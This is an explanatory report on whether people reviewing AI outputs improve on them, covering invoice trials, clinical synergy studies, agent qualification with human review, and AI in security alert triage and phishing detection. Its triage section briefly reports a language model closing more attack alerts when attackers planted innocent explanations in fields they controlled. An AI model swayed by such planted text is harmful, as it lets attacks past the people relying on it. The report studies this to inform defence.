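A firm can run a trial on past cases to test whether its clerks improve on its AI tool. Suppose the tool recommends whether to pay supplier invoices, as in the earlier example.

### Running the trial

1. Decide what counts as a correct decision before anyone sees a result. A payment might count as correct if the amount is right, or only if there is also evidence that the goods arrived.
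2. Collect cases with known answers, such as old invoices that auditors have since checked. The answers must not come from the tool or the clerks in the trial, and neither should have seen them. The mix of cases should resemble ordinary work.
3. Have each clerk record a judgment before the AI output appears.
4. Show the output and record the clerk's final decision.
5. Sort the cases by reliance pattern, which is a record of whether the first judgment, the AI output and the final decision were each right or wrong. There are eight possible patterns.
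6. Compare the accuracy of the first judgments (people alone), the outputs (AI alone) and the final decisions (the two together).

The third step is needed because a clerk who accepts the tool's recommendation may have reached the same answer unaided, so counting acceptances doesn't show how much clerks rely on the tool. For this reason, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) measures reliance only in cases where the person's first judgment differs from the AI's.

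The acceptance rate is also a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose a tool is right two-thirds of the time and clerks follow it two-thirds of the time. The accuracy of their final decisions can range from one-third, if they reject only right outputs, to 100%, if they reject only wrong ones. This range follows from the model in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022).

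Asking for a first judgment changes the arrangement, so a firm that plans to show the recommendation straight away should have a second, randomly chosen group of clerks work that way. The firm won't have this group's first judgments, but it can still count how many wrong outputs they catch and how many right ones they reject.

Counting how often people follow the AI when it is right and when it is wrong also helps a firm choose between two screen designs. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and specifications. The AI was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two sources agreed. Participants who could see that the sources agreed followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Seeing that the sources disagreed didn't change people's decisions. Following a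 mostly correct AI more often tends to raise accuracy, so a firm that recorded only accuracy could wrongly conclude that people's judgment had improved.

### Which disagreements decide the result

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out the conditions the counts must meet for synergy, meaning that people and AI together do better than either alone. Their main theorem assumes that whenever the person and the AI agree, their shared answer is the final decision. Those cases then add equally to the accuracy of the person, the AI and the two together, so only the cases where they disagree determine whether there is synergy.

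When a clerk disagrees with the tool, she can keep her own view or switch to the tool's. If she keeps her view and is right, the combination gains one correct decision over the AI alone. If she keeps it and is wrong, the combination loses one. Switching has the same effect on the comparison with people alone. Under the theorem's assumption, there is synergy exactly when both of these conditions hold:

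- People who keep their own view against the AI are right more often than wrong.
- People who switch to the AI's view are right more often than wrong.

If the AI alone is more accurate than people alone, a firm needs to test only whether people and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone. If they are, they are also more accurate than people alone.

Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. In one, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with a simulated AI. In another, which Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) ran, 21 endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions from video clips with a real AI tool.

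| First judgment | AI output | Final decision | Knee MRI | Colorectal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 947 | 6,464 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 11 | 173 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 202 | 954 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 | 540 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 46 | 827 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 | 251 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | 245 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| Total | | | 1,548 | 10,580 |

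The MRI total is higher than the 1,440 decisions that 12 readers would make on 120 scans. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and the calculations here use its printed counts.

The MRI readers kept their own view against the AI 440 times. They were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, so the combination made 36 fewer correct decisions in these cases than the AI alone. It lost another 10 when the reader and the AI had agreed, because readers abandoned a shared right answer 11 times and a shared wrong answer only once. With 46 fewer correct decisions in total, the combination had an accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.80 for the AI alone and 0.76 for the readers alone. This was slight augmentation without synergy.

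The endoscopists were right to keep their own view 954 times and wrong to do so 251 times. They were right to switch 827 times and wrong to switch 540 times. Together, the endoscopists and the AI scored 0.80, compared with 0.77 for the endoscopists alone and 0.73 for the AI alone.

The endoscopists switched to the AI's answer much more often than the MRI readers did. They switched 77% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and 36% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. The MRI readers switched 16% and 9% of the time, so they mostly ignored the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

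### Synergy in three of seven studies

The same counts are available for all seven studies.

| Study | People alone | AI alone | Together | Kept own view: rightly / wrongly | Switched to AI: rightly / wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
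| Endoscopy, bleeding | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

Synergy appeared in the X-ray, colitis and colorectal studies, but not in the other four. Switching to the AI's view helped on balance in all seven, so the successes differed from the failures in how often people were right when they rejected that view. In all four failures, the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians alone, which fits the average results from earlier experiments.

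Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can make people rely on it too much and stop correcting it. But the MRI readers appear to have relied on the AI too little. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own view 202 times out of 223. They did badly because they also kept it 238 times out of 284 when they were wrong and the AI was right. The other three failures have the same pattern in a milder form, so training these clinicians to be more sceptical of the AI could make their results worse.

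A person and an AI can do better together than either does alone, even if the person usually turns down good advice. Researchers often aim for appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly. In the colitis study, clinicians who were wrong switched to a correct AI answer only 174 times out of 519. The clinicians and the AI together still did better than either alone, because clinicians who kept their own view were right more often than wrong.

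The X-ray study did not meet the theorem's assumption, because doctors abandoned 16 right answers they shared with the AI and corrected only 10 shared wrong ones, a net loss of 6. Campagner and colleagues also prove a version without the assumption, which requires the net gain from keeping one's own view and the net gain from switching to each exceed that loss. In the X-ray study these gains were 36 and 33, so the result was still synergy.

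The theorem is arithmetic, so it holds for any set of counts, but the clinical results are less certain. The paper gives no margins of error, and the same clinicians and cases recur throughout each study, so the decisions aren't independent. The inflammation study's result, 336 against 350, could easily have been reversed. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, which may make different mistakes from a real one.

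### When review removes more errors than it adds

A firm that shows clerks the recommendation straight away can still work out whether their review beats the AI alone. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and the mistaken-override rate is the share of right outputs that they reject. Review reduces the number of errors when:

error rate × catch rate > share of right outputs × mistaken-override rate

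Suppose the tool recommends paying 500 invoices and 10 of those recommendations (2%) are wrong. Clerks catch 60% of the errors, so 4 remain. But the clerks also reject 3% of the 490 correct recommendations, which adds about 15 new errors. The total rises from 10 to about 19, even though the clerks caught most of the tool's mistakes and accepted 97% of its correct recommendations.

To break even, the clerks would have to keep their mistaken-override rate down to about 1.2% (0.02 × 0.60 ÷ 0.98). The limit gets stricter as the tool improves:

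| Share of outputs that are wrong | Highest mistaken-override rate at which review breaks even, if reviewers catch 60% of errors |
|---|---|
| 20% | 15% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 2% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.6% |

Reviewers who helped with last year's tool may therefore do more harm than good with this year's, even if they are no worse at reviewing.

Applying the rule to the MRI study leads to the same conclusion as counting the disagreements. The AI was wrong 306 times, and the readers corrected 203 of those errors, a catch rate of 66%. They also rejected 249 of its 1,242 right answers, or 20%, which is above the rule's limit of about 16%. The result is the same net loss of 46 correct decisions.

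A trial with 500 ordinary invoices would be too small to measure the catch rate well. If those invoices contain 10 errors and clerks catch 6, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A firm can use an ordinary sample to estimate how often the tool is wrong, and a separate set with many more wrong outputs to estimate the catch rate. The second estimate may be too high, because people who keep finding errors are probably more alert than people who rarely see one.

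### Weighting errors by cost

The break-even rule, like accuracy, counts all errors equally. Suppose that paying an invoice the firm doesn't owe costs $1,000 on average, while wrongly holding back a payment costs $50 in delay and staff time. The 6 errors that the clerks catch save $6,000, and the 15 or so mistaken overrides cost about $735. If each review takes $2 of a clerk's time, reviewing all 500 invoices costs another $1,000. The reviews save the firm more than $4,000 overall, even though they nearly double its error count.

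With costs included, review is worthwhile when the left side of the rule times the cost of an uncaught error exceeds the right side times the cost of a mistaken override, plus the cost of reviewing one output. In this example, ignoring the cost of the clerks' time, review is worthwhile once a wrong payment costs about two and a half times as much as a mistaken refusal.

Average costs can mislead if clerks catch the small errors and miss the large ones. Someone who spots duplicate invoices for $40 but misses a forged one for $40,000 has a respectable catch rate but has prevented little harm. It is safer to give each case in the trial its own cost and add up the actual losses under each arrangement. The firm should set these costs before the trial, along with the definition of a correct decision, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards to favor a particular arrangement.

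### Predicting arrangements before trying them

A firm could show clerks the AI's exact confidence, a simple traffic light or nothing, and could let the AI decide any share of cases by itself. Testing every combination would take too many trials. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) used one experiment to predict how several arrangements would perform and a second to check those predictions.

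Their participants classified statements as true or false after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. The estimates were calibrated, so about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true. In the first stage, the team measured how often people were right at each level of AI confidence. If the AI is 95% confident and people who see that figure are right less than 95% of the time, it is better to let the AI decide those cases.

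This happened when the AI was confident, because people gave its estimate too little weight. The best arrangement was therefore to automate the confident cases and give people the uncertain ones along with the AI's estimate. It beat full automation, whereas the similar plan that Xu and colleagues tested gained almost nothing. Showing people the estimate made a negligible difference, so a firm could have left it out.

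In the second stage, each of the five arrangements had an accuracy within 1.6 percentage points of its prediction, which is good evidence that the method works for this task. The method assumes that people respond to a given estimate in the same way, regardless of which other cases the AI decides by itself. It doesn't cover arrangements in which the person judges first.

The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues later used the same human data to estimate what would happen with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from 2026. They estimated that the best arrangement would still send some cases to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. They haven't tested this prediction with new participants, but it is a reason not to assume that the arrangement that worked best last year still does.

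### Qualifying an agent together with its reviewers

When people see only the exceptions, the rule that selects them also needs testing. *READY or Not* (2026), by Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, proposes a procedure for this called READY. It qualifies an AI agent for a task only in combination with a stated rule for human review.

They demonstrate it on clinical audits. An agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gives one of four verdicts and states how confident it is. Under the review rule, the system accepts verdicts at or above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician.

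The team ran 16 agent systems on 750 cases, which they split randomly into two halves. They measured reliability as the share of all cases, reviewed or not, that ended with a correct verdict, and set a target of 76%. On the first 375 cases, they looked, for each system, for the threshold that sent the fewest cases to a clinician while keeping estimated reliability at least five points above the target. They then applied the same threshold to the other 375 cases. A system qualified only if the lower end of the margin of error for its reliability on those cases (a one-sided 95% bound) also reached 76%.

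The held-out half matters because a threshold picked for doing well on one set of cases will usually do somewhat worse on the next. Across a range of targets, only 46% of the frozen rules qualified when the team left out the five-point margin, and 95% qualified when they included it.

Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified at 76%. These four show how different the results could be (the accuracy without review comes from the first half of the cases, and the other figures from the second):

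| System | Correct without review | Sent to a clinician | Reliability with review | Lower bound | Lowest clinician accuracy at which it qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Did not qualify |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

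Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate by themselves, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review because its stated confidence was a poorer guide to which of its verdicts were wrong. GLM-5.2 was more accurate than either and needed little review, but its reliability was so close to the target that the evidence didn't rule out a shortfall. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence levels, and it met the requirement only when a clinician checked every case.

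READY treats operating cost as the cost of running the agent plus the cost of reviews. In the clinical example, the team compares systems by the share of cases they send to review, but a firm can use its own prices. If a run costs $1 and a review costs $40, Sonnet 5 would cost about $12.80 per case and GPT-5.4 about $16.70.

The results also depended heavily on how the team defined success. When the team counted a correct verdict as a failure if the agent had made a serious procedural mistake in reaching it, the share of cases needing review, averaged across the range of targets, rose from 53% to 70%.

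The main weakness is that the team assumed clinicians would reach the right verdict in 90% of the cases sent to review, and did not measure this. The 90% reliability of Gemini-3.1-Pro is that same assumption. When the team lowered the assumed rate to 80%, the average share of cases sent to review rose to 76%, and a clinician had to see every case in 311 of 496 combinations of system and target.

Ninety percent looks optimistic. Final decisions didn't reach it in any of the seven studies Campagner and colleagues analysed, although those studies involved different tasks. The cases an agent is unsure about are also likely to be harder than average, a possibility Chatrath and colleagues raise themselves.

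The last column of the table gives the accuracy clinicians would need on the cases they receive, which is at least 67.7% with Sonnet 5 and at least 80.5% with GPT-5.4. Before relying on either system, a hospital could have its own clinicians judge a sample of cases below the threshold whose correct answers are known, and check that the lower end of the margin of error on their accuracy is above the figure for that system. It would need to repeat the test whenever the agent or the mix of cases changed.

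## Data security: which arrangement is more reliable

The 40% of workers who told Salesforce they trust people alone to keep data safe could have been thinking about whether AI can protect data, for example by spotting an attack or stopping a confidential file from leaving the firm. They could also have been thinking about whether data are safe with AI, for example when someone pastes a customer list into a chatbot. A person could be confident about one and worried about the other. Trials of security tools help to answer the first question, while surveys of what staff type into AI tools are more useful for the second.

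### How people and tools share four security tasks

| Task | What the tool does | What the person does | Errors staff notice | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert triage | Ranks or closes warnings of possible attacks | Investigates the warnings that remain | False alarms, which take up time | Attacks the tool never flags or closes as harmless |
| Phishing detection | Sorts suspicious emails that staff have reported | Confirms or rejects the tool's verdicts | Harmless emails marked malicious | Malicious emails closed as harmless |
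| Classifying confidential files | Labels files, or blocks them from leaving | Corrects labels and releases blocked files | Blocked files that someone needs | Restricted files labelled as ordinary |
| Reviewing access rights | Suggests permissions to remove or rules to add | Approves or rejects the changes | Someone loses access and complains | Someone keeps access they shouldn't have |

In each task, staff see the tool's false alarms as they work, but they learn about its misses only if they look for them or something goes wrong.

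### Which errors a reviewer can reach

In the earlier file-screening example, the tool flagged 190 restricted files and 294 harmless ones, and let 10 restricted files through. An analyst who sees only the 484 flagged files can release the 294 harmless ones but cannot catch the 10 restricted files that the tool missed.

Even a perfect analyst cannot reduce the number of leaks by reviewing only flagged files, because she never sees the 10 restricted files that were not flagged. A real analyst would add to those leaks by releasing some restricted files by mistake. If she recognises 90% of the restricted files in the flagged pile, she releases the other 19, and the number of leaks rises from 10 to 29.

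*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) reports the same result in a mathematical model of security alerts. When analysts have time to check only 12% of the alerts, the system as a whole acts on 97.1% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 12.6%. When they check every alert, the false-alarm rate drops to 0.7%, but the share of attacks the system acts on also falls, to 88.5%. This loss follows from the model's assumption that analysts recognise 90% of real attacks, not from measurements of real analysts.

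Review of flagged cases is still useful, because without it the firm in the example would block 294 harmless files a week, and staff would probably find other ways to send them. But the misses are among the files the tool didn't flag, where they make up about one in 950. An analyst who checked 500 of those files at random would have only about a 40% chance of finding at least one miss. The firm could instead check the riskiest of them, such as large files going to new recipients, or set the tool to flag more, which would catch some of the misses but give the analyst more false alarms to read.

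### False-alarm overload

Large firms employ analysts in a security operations centre to watch for attacks on company computers. Attacks are rare and ordinary activity is constant, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more alerts than the analysts can read.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company with 200 staff and about 415,000 recorded events a day. Simple rules that match known signs of attack found 73% of the attacks but also raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Checking these at five minutes each would take analysts almost 390 hours a day, even though there was only about one false alarm for every 90 events. If the analysts stopped after 100 false alarms, they would find 1% of the attacks.

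Better software can remove much of this overload before a person or a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) reads anything. The best of Canale's detection systems combined weak signals about linked people and devices, and ignored alerts that its rules often raised on normal activity. It found 71% of attacks with 19 false alarms a day. But this kind of tuning lost about two-thirds of the detections on types of attack that were new to the system. Making the company's network ten times larger also halved the share of attacks that analysts would find with a limit of ten false alarms a day.

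For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people who work in security operations at 17 organisations. The paper describes how analysts spend so much time checking false alarms that they risk missing real threats. The practitioners who were handing more work to language models had begun to worry more about missed attacks, because they expected colleagues to rely on the models too much. Most rejected the models for detecting and analysing incidents but valued them for repetitive work such as reports. False alarms may not be every team's main problem, though. An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that practitioners put more weight on organisational problems, such as managers caring about metrics while analysts wanted usable tools.

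Overload also means that "people alone" is rarely an option in alert triage. Nobody reads 415,000 events a day, so software has already selected the ones a person will see.

### Alert triage

Canale also tested placing a language model between the detection software and the analysts. The model read each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it, and could close any alert it was at least 70% confident was harmless. It removed 90% of the false alarms but also closed the alerts for 31–44% of the attacks it saw. It closed more of these alerts when attackers wrote innocent explanations into fields they controlled.

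A stricter arrangement worked better. A fixed rule sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close other alerts only if it was at least 90% confident. With Google's Gemini 4 as the model, the system delivered 61% of attacks to analysts, with 5.8 false alarms a day. The fixed rule alone sent 80% of the detected attacks to analysts, and the model closed none of the 25 left to it. That is encouraging, but a model that wrongly closed one attack in thirty would still have about a 43% chance of closing none of 25. In three new simulations, the system delivered 57% of attacks, and the model closed four attacks. The system found only 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had kept out of the tuning.

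The simulation had unusually complete logs and no human analysts, so its figures include all attacks that reached the queue, whether or not a person would have recognised them.

The design of an AI system can matter as much as the model it uses. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that a redesign cut the share of missed attacks from 40.4% to 3.1% with the same model, alerts and access to evidence. The redesigned system had to state a conclusion before a separate process reviewed it, and it needed stronger evidence to close an alert. Its developers still recommend human review for high-impact decisions.

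*SIR-Bench* (2026) tested another AI agent, which detected 97.1% of real attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. The paper gives typical rates of 85–90% and 70–80% for experienced analysts, but those come from operational data rather than the same cases, so they don't show that the agent is better than analysts.

Analysts can also differ widely from each other. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) reports that three analysts at one organisation worked through the same queue of alerts and escalated 62.2%, 24.2% and 17.2% of them. The analysts with the highest and lowest rates must therefore have disagreed on at least 45% of the alerts. Three people are too few to describe the profession, but if a firm measured "people alone" with one analyst, the result could depend heavily on which analyst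 it chose.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compared analysts working with and without an investigation tool from the company Dropzone AI. Researchers randomly assigned 148 participants, gave them simulated cases, and scored them against experts' answers. Dropzone AI reports that analysts with the tool were 22–29% more accurate and 45–61% faster. The company supported the project, but IT Brief Australia reports that the company did not influence the findings and that the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data. The comparison shows augmentation, meaning that analysts did better with the tool than without it. It can't show synergy, meaning that analysts with the tool did better than either alone, because the tool was not scored by itself. The study also covered only alerts that had already been escalated, as Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report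 Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) notes, so it left out attacks that an earlier stage had closed by mistake.

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire sent to GPT-4 during ten months of real work. About 31% asked the model to explain or write computer commands, and 22% asked for help with writing. The analysts mostly reached their own verdicts, and according to CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, they preferred to receive evidence and context. This is close to a division of labour in which the model explains a command and the analyst decides whether it belongs to an attack. The paper did not assess the accuracy of the model's answers or the analysts' decisions, so it can't show whether that division is reliable. The analysts had also volunteered, and one of them sent about 600 of the queries.

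### Phishing detection

Microsoft ran a randomised trial of its own Phishing Triage Agent, which sorts emails that staff have reported as suspicious. It recruited 167 outside security analysts and gave each a queue of 25 real emails (Bono, 2025, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*). One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it judged malicious at the front of the queue. A third group had the same order but did not know an AI had chosen it.

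Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of that gain came from not reading the emails the agent classified as harmless, which Microsoft's product closes without human review. Bono calculated the effect by combining the analysts' decisions on the flagged emails with the agent's classifications of the rest. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails in the queue, the figure was 3.1 times.

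The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection. To see how analysts would respond to errors, Bono changed some of its verdicts and gave plausible reasons for them, which lowered its accuracy to roughly what Microsoft measures internally. The results for this weaker agent allow a rough comparison of three arrangements. Precision is the share of emails called malicious that really were, recall is the share of malicious emails caught, and F1 combines the two, with 1 as a perfect score.

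| Arrangement | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Agent alone (accuracy set by Bono) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agent closes "harmless" emails, analysts check the rest | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Analysts did much better with the agent than without it, but they showed no sign of improving on the agent alone. As in the file-screening example, when they checked the flagged emails they dismissed some false alarms but also some real threats. They rejected 12% of the agent's correct verdicts that an email was malicious, lowering recall from 0.80 to 0.70. The difference in F1 between the last two rows is small, and the agent's row is an assumption, so the table doesn't prove that the agent should work alone.

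Bono concludes that showing analysts the emails the agent judges harmless has little benefit, because analysts tend to agree with the agent. When the agent wrongly called an email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw that verdict missed the threat, compared with 17% of those working without AI. But the other 54% caught an error that nobody would have seen if the agent had closed the email.

Whether that is worth the trouble depends on the cost of each kind of error. Bono told the analysts that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Applying the trial's results to 1,000 such verdicts, 50 of them wrong, gives these totals:

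| Who decides | Malicious emails missed | Harmless emails called malicious |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | 50 | 0 |
| Analysts who see the agent's verdict | 23 | 133 |
| Analysts without AI | About 9 | About 333 |

Analysts who see the verdict catch 27 more malicious emails than the agent alone, and raise 133 false alarms. Leaving aside the analysts' time, the review is worthwhile if missing a malicious email does more than about five times as much harm as a false alarm. Bono's scoring gave analysts four points for each malicious email they identified and one for each harmless email. At that ratio, closing the emails without review is slightly better. A firm where a single phishing email could expose its customer database might set the ratio far higher. These totals are rough because each analyst saw only one malicious email that the agent had called harmless.

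### Three-way comparisons

In Bono's trial, when the agent's verdicts were left unchanged, F1 was 1 for the agent alone, 0.53 for analysts alone and 0.93 when analysts checked the emails the agent had flagged. The agent's score was already perfect, so this comparison could not have shown synergy.

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, used AI models that made mistakes of their own. It tested people who were not security analysts on phishing emails and on network traffic records, some of which showed intrusions. The figures are F1 scores.

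| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (34 people, 6 emails) | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Intrusion (24 people, 4 traffic samples) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

People and AI together scored best on both tasks, which would count as synergy. Participants also switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one more often than from a right answer to the AI's wrong one (14 times versus 3 on phishing, and 14 versus 5 on intrusions).

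But the AI's own scores come from six emails and four traffic samples. On phishing, it caught all three malicious emails and wrongly flagged two of the three legitimate ones. If it had wrongly flagged only one, its score would have been 0.86 and the synergy would have disappeared. The intrusion result is no more reliable. Everyone did that task alone first and with AI second, so practice may explain part of the gain. The models were also old. The intrusion task used GPT-4, and the phishing task used Llama 2, a small model from 2023.

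None of these studies tested professional analysts alone, a current AI tool that made its own mistakes alone, and the two together on the same cases. A security team that wants to know whether its analysts improve on the tool's results will have to run that trial itself.

### Confidential files and access rights

There is less evidence on the tasks closest to what most people mean by keeping data safe. None of the trials by Microsoft, CSIRO or the Cloud Security Alliance covered classifying confidential files. Results on phishing may not apply to this task, because whether a file is confidential often depends on facts outside it. For example, the same price list might be secret in March and on the firm's website in April. A firm that tests its own tool should include files the tool let through.

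The closest evidence on access rights comes from another Microsoft trial of its own product. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) gave 162 freelance administrators four tasks in a simulated small organisation. The tasks concerned conditional access policies, which are rules about who may sign in to a system and under what conditions. Administrators who could see the agent's suggestions averaged 2.66 out of 4, compared with 1.80 for the others, and worked 43% faster at the same level of accuracy.

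The largest improvement was in finding which standard protective rules were missing. Administrators with AI scored an average of 0.46 out of 1, up from 0.15 without it, but this was still a poor result. Another task was to add new users to the right policies, and an answer earned full marks if it had the right policy and at least half of the right users. In a real firm, each user left out would be a gap in its protection.

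*Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) reports an earlier Microsoft trial, in which administrators using Copilot were about 35% more accurate and took 30% less time on sign-in problems and device management. Neither trial reports a score for the AI alone, and neither asked administrators to review access rights. Such a review might involve deciding whether someone who moved from payroll to marketing still needs the salary files. The person's manager can often answer that, while a tool may only have a record that the account hasn't opened the files for six months.

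### What staff put into AI tools

How safe data are with AI depends heavily on what people give it. Boston 25 News' *79% of workers have entered sensitive info like logins into AI* reports on a survey by Zapier, which sells workplace automation software. Zapier surveyed 1,005 American workers about their use of AI in May 2026. They all worked at companies with at least 500 employees that pay for AI tools, so the results don't describe small firms or workplaces without AI.

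The survey's 79% covers a broad range of information. For example, 36% had entered client names and email addresses, and 31% had entered login details or API keys (codes that give software access to a system). The figure counts respondents who entered such information, whether or not it leaked. Some of the information presumably went into tools the employer had approved for the purpose, and entering a customer's name into an approved tool is much less risky than entering a password into a personal account.

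Among respondents, 26% had used a personal device or account to reach an AI tool their employer blocked, and 24% had tried other workarounds. In total, half had ignored their employer's AI restrictions, or fewer if anyone gave both answers. Among people who used personal AI accounts for work, 53% preferred those tools, 39% said that getting one from their employer was too slow or difficult, and 43% wanted to keep their use private from their employer, which makes it hard for an overseer to monitor.

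In a survey of 1,000 American office workers by CalypsoAI, which sells AI security, 28% said they had submitted proprietary company data to AI, according to HR Dive. This is much lower than 79%, probably largely because of the wording, since many people would not think of a client's email address as proprietary. In the same survey, 52% said they would break their employer's AI policy if it made their job easier. This measures willingness, not behaviour, but it is close to Zapier's 50%.

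Many workers have no AI policy to follow. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Nearly Half of Canadian Workers Have No Employer Guidance* (2026) reports a survey by the International Society of Automation, a professional body, in which nearly half of Canadian office workers had received no guidance from their employer on using AI safely. Western Standard's *Most Canadians see little benefit from AI at work* reports an Angus Reid Institute poll in which 39% of Canadians who use AI at work said their organisation had no AI policy and 30% said it was still working on the rules.

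Guidance may help, but the surveys give reasons to doubt that it is enough. In CalypsoAI's survey, 87% of workers said their employer had an AI policy, but about half would still break it. In Zapier's, 85% said they usually consider whether information is safe to enter, so many of those who entered sensitive data must have thought about it first. Among workers who felt fully confident about the rules, 82% had formal training, compared with 46% of those who weren't very sure. But confident workers can still be wrong, and Zapier did not test whether the trained workers made fewer mistakes.

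eSentire's set-up for its analysts combined rules with technical limits. They could enter only public or non-sensitive internal information, and they reached GPT-4 through a gateway that let the firm monitor use. The firm's agreement with OpenAI provided for deletion of the data after 30 days and ruled out using them for training. A company can go further and have a tool screen text before it reaches an outside chatbot. The tool would then be protecting data from people's use of AI, and a reviewer who saw only the blocked messages would again never see the misses. AI agents with access to company systems bring a further risk, because they can delete or expose data that nobody typed in.

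### Is the preference for people alone justified?

People did better with AI than without it in every trial that compared the two, so the trials don't support keeping AI out of data protection. Companies that sell the tools ran or supported most of those trials, but the CSIRO result points in the same direction. In alert triage, the realistic alternative to a language model is older software, which also raises false alarms and misses threats.

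AI alone doesn't have good support either. Depending on the system and the test, it has done as well as missing 3% of attacks and as badly as closing more than 40% of those it saw, and attackers will look for whatever it misses. For alert triage, the best-supported arrangement is to send the riskiest cases to people automatically, let the AI close only cases within strict limits, and have someone check a sample of what it closed. Canale's simulation supports the first two parts. The reason for sampling is that nobody would otherwise see the attacks the AI wrongly closed. For confidential files and access rights, it is unclear whether workers who prefer people alone are right.

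Workers who meant that data aren't safe with AI have a stronger case, but leaving people in charge does little to address it, because in the surveys it was people who typed in the passwords and got around the restrictions. An employer who hears that staff want humans to keep data safe should find out whether they distrust the security software or their colleagues' use of chatbots. A second reviewer might help with the software but would do almost nothing about the chatbot use.

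## Why reviewers miss AI errors and what helps them catch more

In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw the AI agent wrongly call an email harmless missed the threat far more often than analysts working without AI. Both groups could read the email, so lack of access doesn't explain the difference. Reviewers miss errors for several reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless against another. Telling staff to be more sceptical might help a clerk who accepts everything, but it would lead a clerk who already rejects too many correct outputs to reject even more.

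### Automation bias and complacency

People who trust a tool tend to monitor it less, which researchers call complacency. Checking takes effort and usually finds no errors when the tool is usually right, so neither complacency nor automation bias has to come from laziness. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which over-reliance often reflected this kind of rational trade-off.

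Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran experiments to test whether AI help makes people better at checking AI output. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, from a set of 1,918. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotes, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence.

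The main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower. It judged 60.5% of these correctly. Separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of its output.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
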